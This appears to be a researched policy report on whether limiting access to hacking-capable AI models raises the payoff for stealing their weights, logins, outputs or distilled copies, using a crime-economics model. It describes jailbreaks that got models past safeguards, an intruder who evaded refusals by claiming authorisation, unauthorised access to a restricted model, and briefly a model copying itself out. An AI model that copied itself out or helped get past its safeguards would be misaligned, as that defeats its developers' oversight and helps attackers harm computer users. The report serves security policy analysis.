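# Does restricting access to cyber-capable AI models raise the payoff for stealing them?

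## What is being restricted, and what there is to steal

Some AI language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, have become good enough at reading and writing computer code to break into computers. Since April 2026, the companies that make the strongest models have let only vetted users, mostly security teams, use the models' full hacking ability. They want defenders to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get the same tools. But people who are denied access may be willing to steal these tools. Whether the policy makes theft more attractive depends on what the companies hold back and what a thief could steal.

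Nearly all software contains mistakes, and some are security flaws that let an outsider crash a program, read its data or take control of the machine. A flaw that the software's maker does not know of, or has not yet fixed, is a zero-day. Code or a method that uses a flaw to break in is an exploit. Finding zero-days and writing exploits used to take rare skill. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of zero-days in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes three examples. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another flaw was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million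 times without detecting the flaw. In the Linux kernel, the core of the system on most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

A real intrusion takes more than an exploit. The attacker has to survey the target, get in, and then move from the first machine to the ones that matter. Anthropic says models of the Mythos class can also do much of this, a skill it calls agentic hacking. *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, an article on the legal and policy site Just Security, argues that the main change is in carrying out attacks rather than finding flaws. Attackers have historically exploited only 5 to 6 per cent of discovered flaws, and writing a working attack took experts time and money. Most of the evidence on Mythos comes from Anthropic, which sells it, though the British government's AI Security Institute also judged its hacking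 ability a "step up" from other leading models.

### Three ways to release a model

Training a model produces a very large set of numbers called weights, and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer. The developer therefore has to decide who gets the weights and, if nobody does, who may use the model on its own servers.

Under open release, the developer publishes a model's weights, and anyone may download and run this open-weight model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats such a release as irreversible and the model's safeguards as relatively easy to remove.

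Under general sale, the developer keeps the weights and sells answers to any paying customer, with safeguards against misuse. The clearest case is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic put on sale in June 2026. Separate AI systems called classifiers check for requests about hacking and other dangerous subjects and pass them to a weaker model, which happens on average in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. The safeguards' weak point is the jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get round them. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour, but the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such jailbreaks.

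Restricted access means releasing a model only to vetted users. The weights stay on the developer's servers, as in general sale, but the developer loosens the safeguards for these users. Claude Mythos 5 was offered to a small group of defenders on the same day as Fable 5 and at the same price. It is the same underlying model with the hacking safeguards lifted. OpenAI trained a separate version for its vetted users, GPT-5.5-Cyber, but OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes it as more permissive than the ordinary GPT-5.5 and not significantly more capable. In both cases, the developer is mostly restricting what users are permitted to do with the model's capabilities. Someone who stole the weights behind Fable 5 would therefore have Mythos 5 too.

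### From Glasswing to the June order

In February 2026, OpenAI announced a pilot scheme to give trusted defenders access to more of its models' security skills (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). Anthropic went further in April and did not offer Mythos Preview for public sale. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, with up to $100 million of free use.

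By 7 May, OpenAI's scheme had three levels of access, which the company illustrated with one published vulnerability. Ordinary GPT-5.5 declined to write an exploit for it. For a vetted user, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit but would not run it against a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber, available to an even smaller group, wrote a program for attacking live targets and checked it by breaking into a local test service.

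On 2 June Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed a week later. By then, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), "selective access" had become the industry's way to control its best hacking models while still selling them.

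On 12 June the US government issued Anthropic an export-control order barring every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality on the spot, so it switched both models off for everyone. Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards so that it identified software flaws and, in one case, wrote code that exploited one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed that this justified a recall. In Anthropic's later tests, weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws and produced the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but others could check it by running the same models.

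The order lasted eighteen days. On 26 June the government restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, with a new classifier that stops the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic also promised the government early access to future models for testing. Meanwhile, DW reported, Washington had asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. That limit has also ended, and ordinary customers can now use the main version.

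What remains in December 2026 is a ladder run by the companies. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since 6 October:

- Defense Access, for analysing malicious software and checking flaws, is open to organisations and to individuals who prove their identity. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- Red Team Access, for authorised break-in tests and exploit development, is for organisations only, with up to 75 users each.
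- Specialized Access, for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, allows 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government.

All three tiers include the newest restricted model, Mythos 5.2. OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has a Blue tier that individuals can join and a Red tier for approved organisations. Access to OpenAI's strongest hacking model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires approval beyond the Red tier. OpenAI states that no contract or purchase guarantees entry.

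Access has widened a good deal. Glasswing began with about 50 organisations, and an independent researcher with a passport can now apply for some version of the same access. Each new user makes the ability a little less scarce and adds an account that somebody could steal.

### Four things to steal

"Stealing a model" covers four different acts, and they leave the thief with very different goods.

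| What the thief takes | What the thief then holds | For how long | Can the developer cut it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | The whole model, unmonitored | For good, though newer models overtake it | No |
| Access to the running model | Whatever the hijacked account may do | Until someone notices | Yes, at once |
| The model's abilities, by distillation | A partial copy inside the thief's own model | For good, with the same ageing | Only the supply of further answers |
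| The model's output | Particular flaws and exploits | Until users install a fix | No, but the software's maker can fix the flaw |

**The weights** are the most valuable thing to steal. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, points out that a thief would get the model's capabilities without doing any of the research behind them. Many safeguards are built into the weights, and the thief could remove them and distribute an unconstrained version. Classifiers that run beside the model would not come with the weights. But the thief would need enough computing hardware to run the model, which favours states and large companies over lone criminals.

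A stolen model remains usable, but its lead over other models may not last. In the results accompanying Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3 per cent on a test of rediscovering known flaws. Opus 5.5, which the company sells to everyone, scored 81.3 per cent with its safeguards off, and Mythos 5.2 has since reached 89.6 per cent. A thief who had taken Mythos 5.1 would already hold a model weaker on this test than the one inside a product on general sale.

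*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, identified no confirmed and publicly documented theft of this kind as of December 2025, and no company or government appears to have confirmed one since. The closest public case is the 2024 US indictment of a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets, though not model weights, and sharing them with two Chinese companies, as described in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that no theft has happened, since copying a file leaves the original in place and a company that discovered a theft would have reasons to keep quiet. Without a confirmed case, any estimate of what stolen weights are worth has to come from other markets.

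**Access** is different because the thief gets a login and never holds the model. The login's value depends heavily on how the model is released. A stolen Fable account gives the thief little they could not have bought, but a stolen Mythos account gives them abilities that are not sold to the public, so here restriction does create a new reward for theft. The thief can easily lose that access, however. Anthropic by default keeps 30 days of traffic from its Mythos models for safety monitoring and may withdraw access at its own discretion, and the events of 12 June showed that it can cut off every user in the world on the day it decides to. Anthropic and OpenAI also make logins harder to steal and share. Anthropic requires Defense Access users to replace their API keys (the passwords that programs use to reach the model) at least every seven days, and from 15 December it will ban those keys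 for that tier, as it already does for higher tiers. OpenAI accepts requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from approved network addresses and forbids resale. Even so, Just Security noted that at least one group got into Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's vendors within weeks of its launch.

**Distillation** means training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities. It requires no break-in, only many questions and enough accounts to ask them. This is the best-documented of the four. On 8 September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA, accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) across millions of exchanges with American models since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reported. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware,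 according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

A developer that spots the pattern can close the accounts or answer from a weaker model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5, but it cannot take back what the copyist has already learned. Restriction probably makes copying the model this way harder, because the copyist needs a large number of its answers on hacking. Classifiers withhold those answers when the model is on general sale, and only vetted users receive them under restricted access. Just Security expects the restriction of Mythos to slow copying but not stop it.

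A thief can use a model's **output** without ever touching the model. By early June the first Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and Anthropic said the bottleneck was checking, reporting and patching them. Until a flaw is fixed, its details are useful to an attacker, and they may sit on the computers of a partner or a volunteer maintainer whose security is much worse than Anthropic's. For flaws still awaiting a fix, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, which proves it had the details without disclosing them. Stolen findings lose their value one by one as users install patches, and the model's developer can't revoke them.

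### Compared with what?

A thief's gain from stealing a model is the difference between what it can do and what the thief could have done without it. We therefore can't tell whether restricting a model makes it more worth stealing until we specify what the thief could use instead.

Compared with open release, restricting access trivially raises the payoff for stealing a model, because nobody steals weights that are free to download. But open release gives attackers the model's capabilities anyway, so the smaller reward for theft doesn't protect the people they attack.

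Comparing restriction with general sale under safeguards is harder, and it is the comparison developers face. Someone who stole Mythos Preview between April and June 2026 would have got the strongest coding model anyone had built, as well as its hacking abilities. Anyone can buy that coding ability now that Fable 5 is on sale, so a thief would gain only the abilities that the safeguards block. Those abilities are in the weights whether the model is restricted or sold generally. How much more a thief would gain under restriction than under general sale therefore depends on how well the safeguards hold, because a customer who can jailbreak Fable has little need for a stolen Mythos account. It also depends on how soon an open-weight model can do the same work, since the thief could then use that model for free.

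## Three answers: it raises the payoff, it hardly matters, it lowers theft overall

Most people who have taken a side on this question were writing mainly about something else, such as coups, export controls or open-source software. Some of them think that restricting access to a cyber-capable model raises the payoff for stealing it. Others think it makes little difference, because attackers can already do most of what they want with publicly available tools. A third argument is that restriction reduces theft overall, even if each stolen copy is worth more to the thief.

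### Restriction raises the payoff

The plainest version of this argument is a reader's comment on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers. It responds to *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?*, a post that asks whether a small group could use a model like Mythos to help overthrow a government. The commenter compares Mythos to the exploits it finds. A secret exploit is valuable because nobody has defended against it, and it loses its value once it becomes public and the software's maker can fix the flaw. The commenter thinks the same goes for a machine that finds exploits. If everyone could run Mythos, its exploits would soon be worth little, because anyone could generate them. While only a few people can run it, the exploits and the machine both keep their value.

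On this view, the payoff for theft also grows with time. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in software, gives the maker 90 days before it publishes a flaw. A closed model has no such deadline. The longer it stays closed, the commenter argues, the stronger the incentive for outsiders to "pressure, co-opt, or infiltrate the lab". The commenter compares the model to a radio station in Libya in 1969, the year army officers overthrew the king. When there is only one station, anyone planning a coup needs to control it. The commenter sees only three possible outcomes: someone who holds or wants power gets control of the model, the developer uses it to take power itself, or the model stops being unique because the developer releases it or a rival catches up. Only the third outcome removes the reason to steal the model.

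Much of the comment is about insiders. Suppose an Anthropic employee finds a valuable zero-day in the model's output and sells it to an exploit broker, a firm that buys exploits and resells them, mostly to governments. Would Anthropic notice? Or suppose the volunteer who maintains a widely used program is tired of being poor and sells an exploit they found with Mythos. Neither has to steal the model, because both already have access to its output. The exploits are worth more because other people lack that access. If everyone had the model, somebody else would probably find the same flaw, and a broker would pay less for it.

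The post argues that Anthropic was right to limit access but predicts that the companies will become targets. On its account, a state that can't defend its own systems without a tool held by an American company is not fully sovereign, so governments, corporations and political factions will all want leverage over whoever controls the tool.

Hart (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos breach was humiliating*, an article for The Verge, argues that Anthropic made Mythos "an obvious target" for criminals and for hackers who just like a challenge by presenting it as too dangerous to release. The group that got into Mythos Preview in April seems to have been closer to the second kind. Bloomberg reported that the group used details of Anthropic's other models, leaked in a breach of the training-data company Mercor, to work out where Mythos was online. One member also had access through contract work for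 Anthropic. They did not use Mythos for hacking, partly to avoid alerting Anthropic and partly because they only wanted to play with a new model. If Anthropic had put the model on general sale, they could have paid for it. Pia Hüsch of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, told Hart that many others would want such access, some of them very well funded.

The history of prohibition suggests that people who can't buy something legally may go on wanting it. Leicht's *Cut Off* describes how the list of partners in April included only a limited selection of American companies, leaving out security start-ups in San Francisco, systems integrators on the US east coast and allied governments. Leicht expects this to become normal. US security agencies would get a new model first, then trusted defenders, then companies that pass strict identity checks, and everybody else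 might only get it inside a limited product. Most of those further down the queue will wait, but some are governments, whose spies could try to steal the model.

A market that could serve the others already exists. IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, quotes John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence team, on a growing underground economy in access to AI. Sellers offer logins for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models at discounts of up to 97 per cent, and some promise a free replacement if the developer bans the account. These are mostly logins to models that anyone can buy, so their prices are not evidence that restricted models would sell at a premium. But the sales do show that a thief with a Mythos login would not have to build a sales channel from scratch.

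### Restriction hardly matters

Three days after Anthropic announced Mythos, Nolan (2026) warned in Fortune that the real risks might be out there, in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*. Tom Uren, who writes the security newsletter Seriously Risky Business, made the fullest argument for this in June. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argues that ordinary hacking no longer needs the best models.

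Uren's main example is a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, two models on general sale. The security firm OALABS obtained a copy of his working files from a hijacked server, where he had carelessly edited his CV, with his full name and education on it. His instructions to the models were often vague, but they looked up exposed services, suggested weaknesses, wrote exploit code and collected the data. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he toned down the request, said he had authorisation and carried on.

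Those two models have since fallen behind the frontier. Uren thinks the same man could now do as well with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on the user's own machine. If that is right, a criminal like him has no reason to steal Mythos or to pay someone who has. Uren does not claim that open-weight models are as good as closed ones. Independent testers compared the Chinese open-weight model Kimi 2.5 with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which were one to two months older. Kimi was competitive on structured security tasks but worse at finding and exploiting flaws, the skills that the companies now restrict. Still, Uren expects everyone to have a model as strong as Mythos 5 on their desk eventually. He calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and thinks governments should focus on securing their systems.

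The R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, similarly argues that attackers will press on whether or not American companies slow public access to their best models. It compares scores on CyberGym, a test from the University of California, Berkeley, in which a model must reproduce real software flaws. Mythos Preview scored 83.1 per cent, and Opus 4.6, which anyone could buy, scored 66.6 per cent. R Street also relies on an experiment by Aisle, a start-up that sells help with fixing flaws. Aisle gave small open-weight models the code in which Mythos had found its best-known flaws. All eight models spotted the flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens, and another recovered the core of the 27-year-old OpenBSD bug. Recognising a flaw in code that someone has already picked out is much easier than finding it in a whole operating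 system, so Aisle's result supports a narrower claim than R Street draws.

R Street is more worried about defenders than about theft. Even after the June expansion, Glasswing left out nearly every bank, hospital and utility. R Street argues that if a bank and its attacker had the same model, the bank would have the advantage, because it can scan its own source code and fix a flaw for good. Restriction takes that advantage away from defenders without access, while attackers make do with open-weight models.

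Restriction could still matter during the months before open-weight models catch up. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) accepts this and allows that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. The think tank expects an open version of Mythos within a year, citing AI researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models trail by 6 to 9 months. But it objects that governments and companies are putting money and attention into keeping people out when patching can't keep up with the flaws already reported. The Trump administration, for example, proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

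Lambert is less sure. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, written for Interconnects in the week of the Mythos announcement, Lambert gives a delay of 6 to 18 months and asks whether open models stay 6 to 9 months behind in hacking. Lambert expects them to fall further behind in general ability but to stay fairly close in coding, because anyone can train on public code. Lambert guesses that most hacking skill comes from being extremely good at coding, but admits that nobody outside Anthropic knows how much expert knowledge went into Mythos.

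In a scholarly version of the argument, *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) question whether the model is the right thing to restrict. They attribute hacking ability to the model together with its harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and ways to check its work. They built a harness around a tiny open-weight model, and the complete system found all nine flaws they had planted in a program. When they removed the parts they had made by hand, including a library of prepared attacks, the model alone triggered none of the flaws and pointed to the right line of code for only two. The result is stronger evidence about the handmade parts than about small models, and finding nine planted flaws is very different from finding real ones in Firefox.

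The paper also describes a larger project by another team, AgentFlow. Its researchers had a program redesign the harness around an open-weight model, ran the result for seven days on 192 specialised chips and found ten zero-days in a commercial-grade web browser. The browser's maker confirmed all ten. An attacker who can do that has less to gain from a stolen model. A thief who gets the weights of Mythos without Anthropic's harness may also get less than Anthropic's published results suggest. Riegler and colleagues still call restriction "necessary but not sufficient".

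### Restriction lowers theft overall

The Mythos Preview break-in also supports the opposite conclusion, that Anthropic had let in too many people. In *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), David Lindner, the security chief of the software firm Contrast Security, said that a list of 40 companies probably meant thousands of people, so a leak was bound to happen, and that every addition made one more likely. He also assumed that if a group on Discord could get in, China already had, though he offered no evidence.

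Restricting access can also leave fewer places to steal the weights from, because a developer with a few hundred vetted customers can keep its model in fewer data centres than one that sells worldwide. Leicht notes that many countries outside the United States have not even begun to think about securing their data centres.

Restriction's clearest advantage over general sale is that it makes distillation harder. Leicht cites reports that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, which trail the leaders by 6 to 9 months, owe part of their success to nearly unlimited access to American models. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), the copying that US agencies described in September targeted Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, all of which their makers sell to the public. If distillation keeps the open-model lag short, restricting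 a model might also lengthen that lag, which would help defenders but keep a stolen copy valuable for longer.

The argument about theft of the weights themselves is instead that they were worth stealing anyway. Two months before Anthropic announced Mythos, Bengio and colleagues described closed models as attractive targets for everyone from amateur hackers to nation-states, and RAND, an American research organisation, published advice on guarding weights in 2024. The question is how much restriction adds to the motives thieves already had.

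Dave Banerjee's blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?* lists those motives. Banerjee dictated it in seven minutes and polished it for an hour, and two of its seven entries are actually reasons not to steal weights. But it covers the motives well, and it makes it simple to check which of them change when a developer decides who may buy access.

| Possible motive | Banerjee's view | Does it depend on who may buy access? |
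|---|---|---|
| Sell answers from the stolen model | Unprofitable, since the developer can run it more cheaply, except perhaps if the public can't buy the model | Yes |
| Learn how the developer built the model | The weights reveal the model's architecture and not much else | No |
| Strip out the safeguards and misuse the model | A real motive, for example for mass surveillance or weapons development | Not if the safeguards on the public version hold |
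| Sell the weights to another state | Might bring in more than $100 million, but less if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind | A little, because a state that can't buy access has more reason to pay |
| Get a frontier model before the public does | Valuable if the model speeds up AI research | Yes |
| The model copies itself out | Possible if the model has goals that its developer did not intend | No |
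| Publish the weights on principle | Possible for activists, unlikely for states | No |

Most of these motives don't depend on who may buy access. A spy agency that wants to remove the safeguards will want the weights whether or not the public can buy a safeguarded version, and activists who think all weights should be freely available would still object if anyone could buy access.

Banerjee doubts that a thief could make money by selling answers even from an unreleased model, because the developer would respond by releasing it and undercutting the thief. But a developer that has withheld a model for safety reasons may be unwilling to release it, so the thief could keep selling answers for longer than Banerjee expects. Banerjee's discussion of getting a model early mainly concerns models that a company is still developing or using only internally. Those exist under every release policy, although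 restriction can add months to the time before the public has comparable models.

Lambert's essay estimates that a thief might need about 100 high-end chips, at roughly $10,000 a day, to run a model of Mythos's size, and that it might still run slowly. Most of the states and well-funded groups that could afford this will have wanted the weights of the best American models for years, so restriction may not attract many new thieves.

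Restriction also gives defenders time. A year before Mythos, *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) argued for what it calls differential access, which means shaping who gets a model's hacking abilities so that defenders benefit more than attackers. It recommends spreading access to weaker models widely. For the most dangerous models it recommends "deny by default", where only a few chosen defenders get access, after strict vetting and under constant monitoring. In one version, a government or company keeps the model to itself and uses it to run test attacks on other organisations, which receive the findings without getting access to the model.

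The authors concede that restrictions can't fully stop an adversary, who may use open models "just behind the frontier", steal a better one or build one. They want defenders to get the model quickly, because withholding it from everyone would leave organisations exposed to attackers who have something similar. On this view a developer should expect a thief to succeed eventually and make sure there are fewer flaws left to find by then. In April, for example, Mozilla said it had used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. A thief who stole the model afterwards could not have used those flaws against people who had installed the update.

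### Where they disagree

These positions conflict less than they seem to, and the remaining disagreements are mostly about facts. A model can be worth more to a thief and still be stolen less often, because a thief also has to consider the money and effort an attempt would take and the chance that it fails.

One is the size of the **scarcity premium**, the extra price a good fetches because few people can get it. The LessWrong commenter's argument depends on this premium being large, and it treats a machine that finds exploits as if it were an exploit. But publishing an exploit shows the software's maker exactly what to fix, whereas releasing the machine fixes nothing until somebody uses it to find flaws and then repairs them. So general release might reduce the value of the machine's output more slowly than publication reduces the value of an exploit.

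Even a large premium matters only if more people respond to it, and thieves probably vary a lot in how they respond to price. An intelligence service that already wants the weights badly may not be able to try much harder, while an underpaid maintainer who has a zero-day and knows a broker may be much easier to tempt. Banerjee adds that a thief might get only one chance, because the company would tighten its security afterwards. That would give the thief a reason to save the attempt for a model that is especially hard to get.

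The open-model lag limits how long any premium can last. By Lambert's figures, a thief would have six to 18 months before a free model could do the same work. Uren would say the lag is already close to zero for everyday crime. It may be longer for finding new flaws than for ordinary break-ins, in which case Uren and the commenter could both be right about different thieves.

Both sides base their arguments on **the repairs made while access is restricted**. Supporters of restriction argue that vetted users fix flaws before anyone else gets the model, while R Street argues that some flaws go unfixed because the people responsible for the software were not given access.

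**Enforcement** is the last point of disagreement, and the least discussed. Restriction should make misuse easier to spot, since a developer with a short list of customers can log what each one does. Banerjee suggests that developers could also train a secret passphrase into a model. If a thief sold access to a stolen copy, the developer could type in the phrase and recognise its own model. Both methods depend on someone checking. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher whom Hart interviewed, said Anthropic should have been able to detect the Discord group from its own logs. The group had been using Mythos Preview for about two weeks when a reporter exposed it.

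## How a thief's expected gain is calculated

Economists who study crime calculate a thief's expected gain from the value of the loot, the chance of getting it, the cost of trying and the risk of punishment.

### The formula

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to do better from it than from using their time and money in some other way. On this view offenders have ordinary motives but face different costs and benefits from other people. Suppose an offence brings in an income Y. There is a chance q that the courts convict the offender, and the punishment is as bad for the offender as losing an amount F. On average the offender ends up with

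(1 − q) × Y + q × (Y − F) = Y − q × F

The last term, the expected punishment, is often small. *Crime, Punishment, and the Market for Offenses* (Ehrlich, 1996) gives American figures for 1991. For every hundred burglaries the police knew of, about one burglar went to state prison, and burglars served 22 months on average. The expected punishment for one burglary was therefore 1 per cent of 22 months, or about a week in prison.

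Ehrlich also subtracts the direct cost of getting the loot, including the trouble of avoiding capture, and the wages the offender could have earned legally. Both go into a single cost, C. Stealing from an AI company needs one more change, because an attempt may well fail. In place of a certain income Y, the thief has a chance p of getting loot worth V:

expected gain = p × V − C − q × F

The thief pays C whether or not the attempt works, and a failed attempt can still lead to punishment. (Becker uses p for the chance of conviction, which is q here.)

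V is the hardest term to pin down. It counts only the thief's advantage over the best lawful substitute, and that advantage ends when the substitute catches up:

V = monthly advantage × months it lasts

A second RAND report, on protecting AI companies' research methods, supports splitting V this way. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) expect attackers to choose targets partly by "shelf life", which can range from weeks to years depending on how fast the field overtakes a secret and how soon someone else discovers it. Weights are simpler to value than methods because a thief with enough hardware can run them immediately. A stolen training method is valuable only to a thief who has the computing power, data and engineers to use it, or who has a buyer with those resources.

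Valuing every month of the advantage equally overstates the thief's gain, since rivals usually catch up gradually. An advantage of $2 million a month is worth $12 million if it lasts six months and then vanishes, but $6 million if it shrinks evenly to zero over those six months.

How long a thief would otherwise wait for a substitute also varies. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models how long various groups take to get a substitute for a restricted model, counting only substitutes adequate for the job in question. A model that finds flaws may not replace one that can carry out a whole intrusion. The paper also allows for several routes at once, such as a rival's release, distillation or access bought through a middleman. If two independent routes each take a year on average, and each route's chance of success stays the same from month to month, the average wait for the first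 to succeed is about six months. Illegal routes count too, so a thief who can already get a good distilled copy has less to gain from stealing the weights.

### What restriction does to each term

The table compares restricted access with general sale under safeguards for each of the four things a thief might take.

| Target | V | p | C | q × F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Up if the public can't buy any version of the model, otherwise about the same | Down if the developer runs the model in fewer places | About the same | About the same |
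| A login | Up, from very little | Down, though each new user adds an account to steal | Up | Up |
| A distilled copy | Up for hacking skill | Down a lot | Up | About the same for copyists abroad |
| Flaws and exploits found by the model | Unclear | Unclear | About the same | Unclear |

The payoff for stealing a model's weights depends on whether the developer restricts the whole model or only some of its abilities. If the developer withholds the whole model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, the thief also gains its ordinary abilities, which would otherwise be on sale. Adding a vetted tier to a model on general sale, as with Mythos 5 and Fable 5, should have little effect on the payoff, because the weights are the same with or without the tier.

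Restricting access creates most of a login's value, but the close monitoring that comes with it lowers the thief's expected gain by making punishment more likely and shortening the time the login can be used. The shorter period of use reduces the gain even if the case never reaches court.

The best lawful alternative to distillation is to do the research oneself, so V is roughly the money and time the copyist saves. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said copying campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios. Restricting access doesn't change that saving, but it lowers p and raises C.

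Restricting access could raise or lower the payoff from stealing findings, since outsiders are less likely to find the same flaws but vetted users are working to get them fixed. The chance of theft depends on how many people handle the findings, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue about research secrets.

### The break-even rule

Suppose restriction changes only p and V, and leaves C, q and F alone. The costs then cancel out of the comparison, and restriction raises the thief's expected gain only if

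V under restriction ÷ V under general sale > p under general sale ÷ p under restriction

Restricting access makes theft more attractive only if it raises the value of a stolen model by a larger factor than it reduces the chance of success. If restriction halves the chance of success, a stolen model has to be worth more than twice as much for the thief's expected gain to rise.

In an invented example, a thief has a 5 per cent chance of stealing the weights of a model on general sale. The weights would give the thief an advantage worth $2 million a month for six months, and C and q × F total $0.4 million. Restriction then takes the whole model off public sale and raises the advantage to $3 million a month.

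| Invented case | p | V | p × V | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General sale | 5% | $12m | $0.60m | $0.20m |
| Restricted, much harder to steal | 3% | $18m | $0.54m | $0.14m |
| Restricted, slightly harder to steal | 4% | $18m | $0.72m | $0.32m |
| General sale, three months instead of six | 5% | $6m | $0.30m | −$0.10m |
| Restricted, three months instead of six | 3% | $9m | $0.27m | −$0.13m |

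V has grown by a factor of 1.5, so the break-even chance of success is 5 per cent divided by 1.5, or about 3.3 per cent. Restriction makes theft more attractive if p, the chance of success, is above that figure, and less attractive if it is below. Nobody can estimate p that precisely for real weights, especially as Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft to estimate it from, so anyone who is sure which way restriction changes the payoff for stealing weights is probably assuming a value for p without saying so.

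A change in p × V or in the thief's costs also produces a larger percentage change in the gain. Between general sale and the 4 per cent case, p × V rises by 20 per cent, but the gain rises by 60 per cent because the costs stay the same. If the developer's extra security raised those costs from $0.40 million to $0.52 million, it would cancel the whole increase in the gain.

That response is quite likely. In Ehrlich's account of crime as a market, people who expect larger losses spend more on protection, which raises offenders' costs and lowers their net return. A developer that believes its model is unusually dangerous has a similar reason to guard it better. Holding C fixed simplifies the rule but probably overstates how much restriction helps the thief.

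Halving the months makes theft unprofitable for this thief under both policies, which is roughly Uren's argument about open-weight models put into numbers. A thief with a better chance of success might still try. With a 10 per cent chance, the thief would expect to gain $0.2 million in the three-month case under general sale.

The example assumes that thieves care only about the average result. In the American crime statistics that Becker cites, offenders responded more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of the sentence, and Becker infers that they tended to like risk. Restriction makes the prize larger but the theft less likely to succeed. Some people who like risk would prefer a 3 per cent chance of $18 million to a 5 per cent chance of $12 million, even though it is worth less on average. An employee with a good salary and a clean record may well prefer to avoid risk.

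### Selling copies

In the example, V is the model's value to someone who uses it. A thief who sells the weights may get much less, because weights are a file and the buyer can sell copies too.

Ali, Chen-Zion and Lillethun study this problem in *Reselling Information* (2020), which models bargaining over information in general. One seller has information that several buyers want, and nobody can make a binding promise not to resell it. Once one buyer has it, there are two sellers, and each would rather accept a low price than lose the sale to the other. If offers come frequently enough, a buyer loses very little by waiting for a better one, so the price falls to almost nothing. Buyers expect this, so each would rather wait for someone else to buy first, and even the original seller may end up with nothing.

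The seller can do better by refusing to deal with anyone else until one chosen buyer has paid, but this works only once. Suppose ten buyers each value the weights at $1 million, and each splits the gain equally with the seller. A seller who could prevent resale would make $5 million. With resale, the seller can make at most $0.5 million this way.

A seller could avoid losing revenue to resale by collecting money before handing over the information. With ten buyers, the seller first sells worthless tokens to nine of them, then sells the information to the tenth. The nine buy tokens to avoid being the one who pays full price, and they expect to get the information almost free afterwards. In theory, the seller makes as much as if resale were impossible. In practice, nine criminals or spy agencies would have to pay a stranger in advance, which seems hard to arrange.

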